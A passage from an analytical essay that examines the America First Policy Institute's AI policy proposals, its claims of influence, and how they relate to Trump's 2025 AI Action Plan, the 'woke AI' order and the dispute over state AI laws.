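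Trump's order rests on the government's power to choose what it buys, so a legal duty to disclose would probably need a statute, though incentives might not. AFPI's proposal would leave companies free to decide how their models behave, so it does not directly contradict the order's position that the government should be reluctant to regulate private AI.

Critics object that the government is replacing one bias with another. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable, because companies would have to match an agency's definition of truth and neutrality to win contracts. The order's text partly supports this objection. It names only one ideology, DEI, and defines it to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which scholars study and dispute. A cautious company might train its model to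 avoid these subjects altogether. If it used the same model for all its customers, the change would also affect many users outside the government.

The administration replies in the order that some models had already sacrificed accuracy to ideology. Its clearest example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. On this view, the government is only declining to buy a defective product. That is a reasonable answer for plain factual errors, but it does not settle who should judge neutrality on contested questions.

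Trump's remarks weakened the case for neutrality. At the signing, he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). This appeal went beyond federal contracts and singled out one side's politics.

AFPI's agenda offers a similar defense. It cites studies that found anti-conservative bias in AI models, and argues that a few technology companies already decide which values reach billions of users. The objection applies less to AFPI's disclosure proposal than to the order, because publishing those values would let users judge for themselves. AFPI also proposes that the government test American and foreign models for false or deceptive outputs, "including woke ideology and CCP propaganda". The objection applies fully to that proposal, because officials would have to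 decide what counts as woke.

OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures for checking the models they buy. It is harder to establish whether the rules have changed those models. The Wilson Center cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. One of them was the General Services Administration, which negotiates AI deals for the rest of the government.

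| Order | Where AFPI agrees | What AFPI adds | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Faster permits for large projects | November 2025: a "Gold Permit", incentives for self-supplied power, protection for household bills. 2026: changes to permitting law | Two projects in FAST-41 and four federal sites chosen by August; no completed data centers |
| Exports | Wide adoption of American AI abroad | November 2025: a global ban on selling key chipmaking equipment to China | 33 consortia chosen; new chip controls, but no equipment ban |
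| Woke AI | Opposition to political bias in AI; disclosure as a remedy | November 2025: disclosure of values in models sold to everyone | OMB guidance in force for federal purchases; little evidence of its effect |

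## AFPI's response and its claims of influence

AFPI does not appear to have claimed credit for the Action Plan, or to have commented on it when it came out. When AFPI introduced its first AI team in October 2025, the team's chair said the plan had inspired AFPI's approach. AFPI's claims of influence instead concern its 2022 agenda, which does not mention AI, and a White House framework from March 2026.

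### July 2025

On July 23, the day the plan and the orders came out, AFPI announced a lawsuit over female athletes' free speech in Oregon and an analysis of that summer's tax law. AFPI's website lists ten publications for July 21 to 25, none with AI in its title. The list for July 30 to August 1 has one possible exception, an interview in which the economist Steve Moore discussed taxes, energy and the "AI Boom". AFPI's titles from mid-August do not mention the plan either. On July 31, its energy team welcomed a rollback of greenhouse gas rules, but the team's list of publications for that summer includes nothing about the data center order.

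Other conservative groups responded at once. The Heritage Foundation (2025) described the plan as "a call for a new industrial renaissance" on the day of its release. The next day, the White House collected praise from many groups in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan*. It quoted Heritage, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, and trade associations for soft drinks, real estate and mining, but not AFPI.

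None of this proves that AFPI was silent, since its staff may have welcomed the plan on television or social media. The White House chose whom to quote, mostly to show support from the technology industry. AFPI had also not yet set up an AI team, so it may have had nobody whose job was to respond.

### AFPI builds on the plan

AFPI announced its artificial intelligence team on October 15, 2025. *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) describes AI as a "new policy area" for the organization. The chair, former Utah congressman Chris Stewart, said AFPI's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan". Yusuf Mahmood, who had studied deregulation for AI infrastructure at Harvard Law School, became policy director.

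Dean Ball, who had drafted most of the plan, joined AFPI as a visiting fellow. He is the closest personal link between AFPI and the plan, but he joined AFPI after working at the White House, so his appointment is not evidence that AFPI's ideas had reached him earlier. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he left the White House on August 11 to return to another think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation. OpenAI later hired him to start in July 2026, according to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*.

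AFPI's agenda followed in November, along with the $10 million initiative, which the institute called the conservative movement's largest investment in AI policy. A Washington Post story, published in the Daily Herald as *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, presented the initiative as an attempt to give Republicans a message on AI that would appeal to Trump's base. Many of his supporters worried about jobs and electricity bills, while he was often surrounded by technology industry donors.

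AFPI shared the White House's goal of beating China, but it also warned against "blind optimism", by which it meant speeding up AI without any guardrails. Its clearest addition to the plan was on children. The America First Policy Institute proposed that companies should have to:

- verify the ages of people who use chatbots and app stores
- detect dangerous conversations between chatbots and minors, and report them to parents and the government
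- stop chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide or sexual content with minors

It also wanted to outlaw all AI-generated sexual images of minors. The plan has no recommendations on how chatbots should treat children.

These rules would have drawbacks that AFPI did not discuss in the agenda. Companies would have to check adults' ages to identify minors, and monitor private conversations to report dangerous ones. A ban on whole topics may also conflict with the First Amendment, an issue AFPI took up in an April 2026 paper on chatbot regulation.

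AFPI's proposals for workers were closer to the plan, which already included retraining for displaced workers and the use of labor market data. AFPI wanted better data on how AI changes the demand for skills, more vocational training and apprenticeships, and voluntary guidance on making AI agents reliable. Stewart told the Post that AFPI was "just barely beginning to put out really good ideas", and he offered few specifics.

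The guidance on agents was the newest of the three ideas, but it would do little for most of the workers AFPI wanted to protect from being replaced by "incompetent, unreliable AI". Employers have more reason to replace people with agents that work well, so better agents could lead to more job losses.

AFPI has since become more optimistic about AI's effect on employment. In the agenda it listed "large-scale job displacement" among the harms that unchecked AI could cause, but in August 2026 it published "American Workers Are Winning the AI Era", a brief disputing predictions of a jobs catastrophe.

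### The dispute over state AI laws

AFPI and the White House both wanted a national AI policy, but AFPI was more protective of state laws. The plan recommended considering a state's AI rules when awarding federal funds, about three weeks after the Senate removed a moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called the plan an attempt to revive "some version" of that moratorium. The Economic Security Project's *Trump’s New AI Action Plan bullies states from regulating AI* (2025) similarly complained that agencies would threaten states' AI funding. Alliance for the Future, which supported the plan, described the same incentive more favorably, saying that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed to get federal support.

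The plan did not define which rules were too burdensome and which were "prudent", so a state considering a child-safety law could not tell how federal officials would treat it.

In November 2025 the Post obtained a draft executive order that would have gone further, by restricting funding for states that had their own AI rules and directing the Justice Department to challenge those rules in court. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Florida governor Ron DeSantis, both Republicans, defended the states' right to set their own policies. Stewart and Mahmood said they supported Trump's policies, but that the White House seemed to be "listening to some concerns". Stewart added that he thought White House officials understood "that states’ rights are important".

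Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, in December. In *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*, Mahmood (2025) praised the order for identifying the threat from state laws that "mandate ideological outcomes". He also welcomed its call for Congress to protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities.

In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, AFPI explained which state laws it wanted to keep. It approved of the transparency and child-safety measures that Utah and Arkansas had passed, and wanted federal standards to build on them. It objected to "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Colorado had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. AFPI was concerned about disparate impact, the idea that a system can be discriminatory because its results differ between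 groups, even if nobody intended that. A law based on this idea would give developers a reason to adjust a model's outputs to even out the results, which AFPI regarded as forcing diversity, equity and inclusion into AI.

AFPI argued that federal action against state laws should therefore be "judicious and exacting" and target only the worst of them. It considered transparency rules different because they let customers see which values a company has built into a model, and go elsewhere if they dislike them, without requiring the company to adopt particular values.

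That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't address the industry's main complaint, which is having to follow 50 different sets of rules. Fifty transparency laws could be expensive to follow even if they were all politically neutral. AFPI proposed a single federal standard, but under its approach the acceptable state laws would stay in force until Congress passed that standard.

AFPI's child-safety proposals also blur its distinction between informing the public and controlling outputs. A ban on discussing certain subjects with minors dictates what a model may produce, which is what AFPI accused Colorado of doing. There are good reasons to treat children differently, but they depend on the purpose of the law rather than on this distinction.

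AFPI may have helped to soften the December order. The Post's description of the November draft mentions no protection for children, while Mahmood could point to such protection in the final version. But the Post described only part of the draft, and others on the right also argued for the states. Stewart's remarks show that he knew something of the White House's thinking, but they don't show that he changed it.

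### What AFPI has claimed

AFPI's best-known claim of influence predates the plan. In May 2025, AFPI announced in *Trump Administration Enacts or Advances Over 86% of America First Agenda* that the administration had "advanced or enacted, in whole or in part" more than 86% (about 169) of the 196 federal policies in its 2022 agenda. The figure covers Trump's first 100 days, which ended almost three months before the White House published the plan. The examples AFPI chose concern the border, the economy, drug cartels, parents' rights and manufacturing.

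The claim is also weaker than the percentage suggests. AFPI counted a policy even if the administration had only begun to act on part of it. Some of the policies were Trump's before they were AFPI's. AFPI's first example is the restart of construction on the border wall, which he had promised in 2016. AFPI wrote of "sweeping alignment", and its interim chief executive, Greg Sindelar, credited Trump with keeping his promises. Strictly speaking, AFPI was claiming that the government agreed with it, not that it had persuaded the government.

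In *AFPI Marks Fifth Anniversary, Highlighting a Year of Action and Results*, Sindelar (2026) raised the figure to nearly 91%. If AFPI was still counting the same 196 policies, that is an increase of about nine policies in a year. He also said that more than 96 alumni had joined the executive branch and six AFPI leaders had joined the cabinet.

GPAHE's *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, a critical report by an advocacy group that monitors extremism, gives a lower count of 27 former AFPI officials in the second Trump administration, compared with eight from Heritage. GPAHE counted what it called "principals", so it probably left out junior staff. Either count shows that AFPI had allies throughout the government, but not that any of them worked on AI.

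AFPI's most direct claim about AI policy concerns the legislative framework that the White House published on March 20, 2026. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI: National Framework Will Help Ensure American AI Dominance*, said that the framework "includes America First recommendations". He may have meant AFPI's own recommendations, since AFPI's agenda has "America First" in the title, or those of the wider movement. The timing fits a claim of influence better than it does for the July plan, because AFPI had published its proposals on children, workers and household energy bills four months before the framework. But the December order had already asked for a framework that protected children and prevented censorship, so the White House did not need AFPI to suggest those subjects in March.

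In June, Trump signed an order letting national security agencies test the most powerful AI models if developers agreed. Mahmood (2026), in *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, said the order advanced the AFPI agenda's mission of "complete AI dominance" and offered AFPI's help in carrying it out. He did not say AFPI had proposed the order. The statement wrongly dates the agenda to "earlier this year".

AFPI has mostly continued to support the administration. In August 2026 it sided with the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) after a federal court set aside the department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In September Michael Faulkender, the new chair of AFPI's AI team, argued for using existing government powers to deal with national security risks from AI. This fits the role that AFPI's executive vice president, Chad Wolf, described to Axios as an "outside support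 system". An organization in that role will often agree with the White House, whether or not it has influenced White House policy.

### Testing the case for influence on the plan

AFPI could have influenced the plan without saying so. The evidence for this would be stronger if AFPI had proposed something first, if the proposal was distinctive, if someone could have carried it to the people writing the plan, and if few others were asking for the same thing. Four parts of the plan have the best claim to an AFPI connection:

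| Part of the plan | AFPI's earlier position | Was it distinctive? | Who else wanted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster environmental permits | 2022 energy chapter | No, AFPI wanted to restore reforms from Trump's first term | Many organizations that sent comments |
| Keeping power plants open | 2022 energy chapter | No, it was a familiar argument for coal | The mining industry, which praised this part of the plan |
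| Reviewing rules that hinder AI | The 2024 draft order, which AFPI disowned | No | The Republican Party, in its 2024 platform |
| Removing political bias from AI | Complaints about social media, not AI models | No | Trump, in his January 2025 order |

AFPI took up permits and power plants early, but so did many others. The Gold Permit and the ban on chipmaking equipment would have been much better evidence of AFPI's influence, but neither is in the plan.

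The best argument for AFPI's influence is that its former leaders held relevant government posts. AFPI's list of former leaders includes Kevin Hassett, who had chaired its board of academic advisers and became Trump's economic policy assistant. Trump's January order required the plan's authors to coordinate with the holder of that post. The list also includes Lee Zeldin, who went on to run the Environmental Protection Agency, one of the agencies assigned work under the data center order. Either man could have passed on AFPI's ideas, but there is no public record that he did. The plan's three official authors, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, are not on the list.

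Even cabinet members could not add passages to the plan on their own. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left government, Ball said that he "personally held the pen" for most of the process. Agencies sent in changes, some of which contradicted each other, and the drafter had to resolve the conflicts. In late May, Rubio reorganized the National Security Council, and much of its AI work moved to Ball's office, OSTP, giving it more control within the White House.

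Ball had to consider what conservatives outside the government would accept. In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), he described looking for a path that could "cobble together all the different coalitions" on the right. Some of these conservatives were close to libertarians, while others distrusted the big technology companies because of their effects on children, the economy or politics. AFPI had campaigned against Big Tech for years, so it may have influenced the plan just by being part of an audience that Ball wanted to satisfy. Such influence would leave few traces, and its success would have been limited, because that audience got the passages it wanted on political bias but nothing on chatbots and children.

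In the same November story, the Post wrote that AFPI had developed policies on immigration, trade and taxes that Trump's administration quickly put into effect, but it attributed the White House's approach to AI largely to staff with deep ties to the technology industry. It named Sacks, a venture capitalist; Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale AI; and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Post's account leaves out Ball, who told *Scaling Laws* that much of his background was in state and local policy. He too had no known connection to AFPI before the plan.

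Several organizations have a better documented claim than AFPI to have influenced the plan. Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" its response to the government's request for information. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors said much the same about its submission. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025) also mentioned that the group had sent comments, but did not claim that officials had adopted them. Companies and lobbyists like to look influential, and a match between a comment and the plan doesn't prove that the comment influenced the plan. Still, these groups had sent dated proposals on AI to the office writing the plan, and no such submission from AFPI has come to light.
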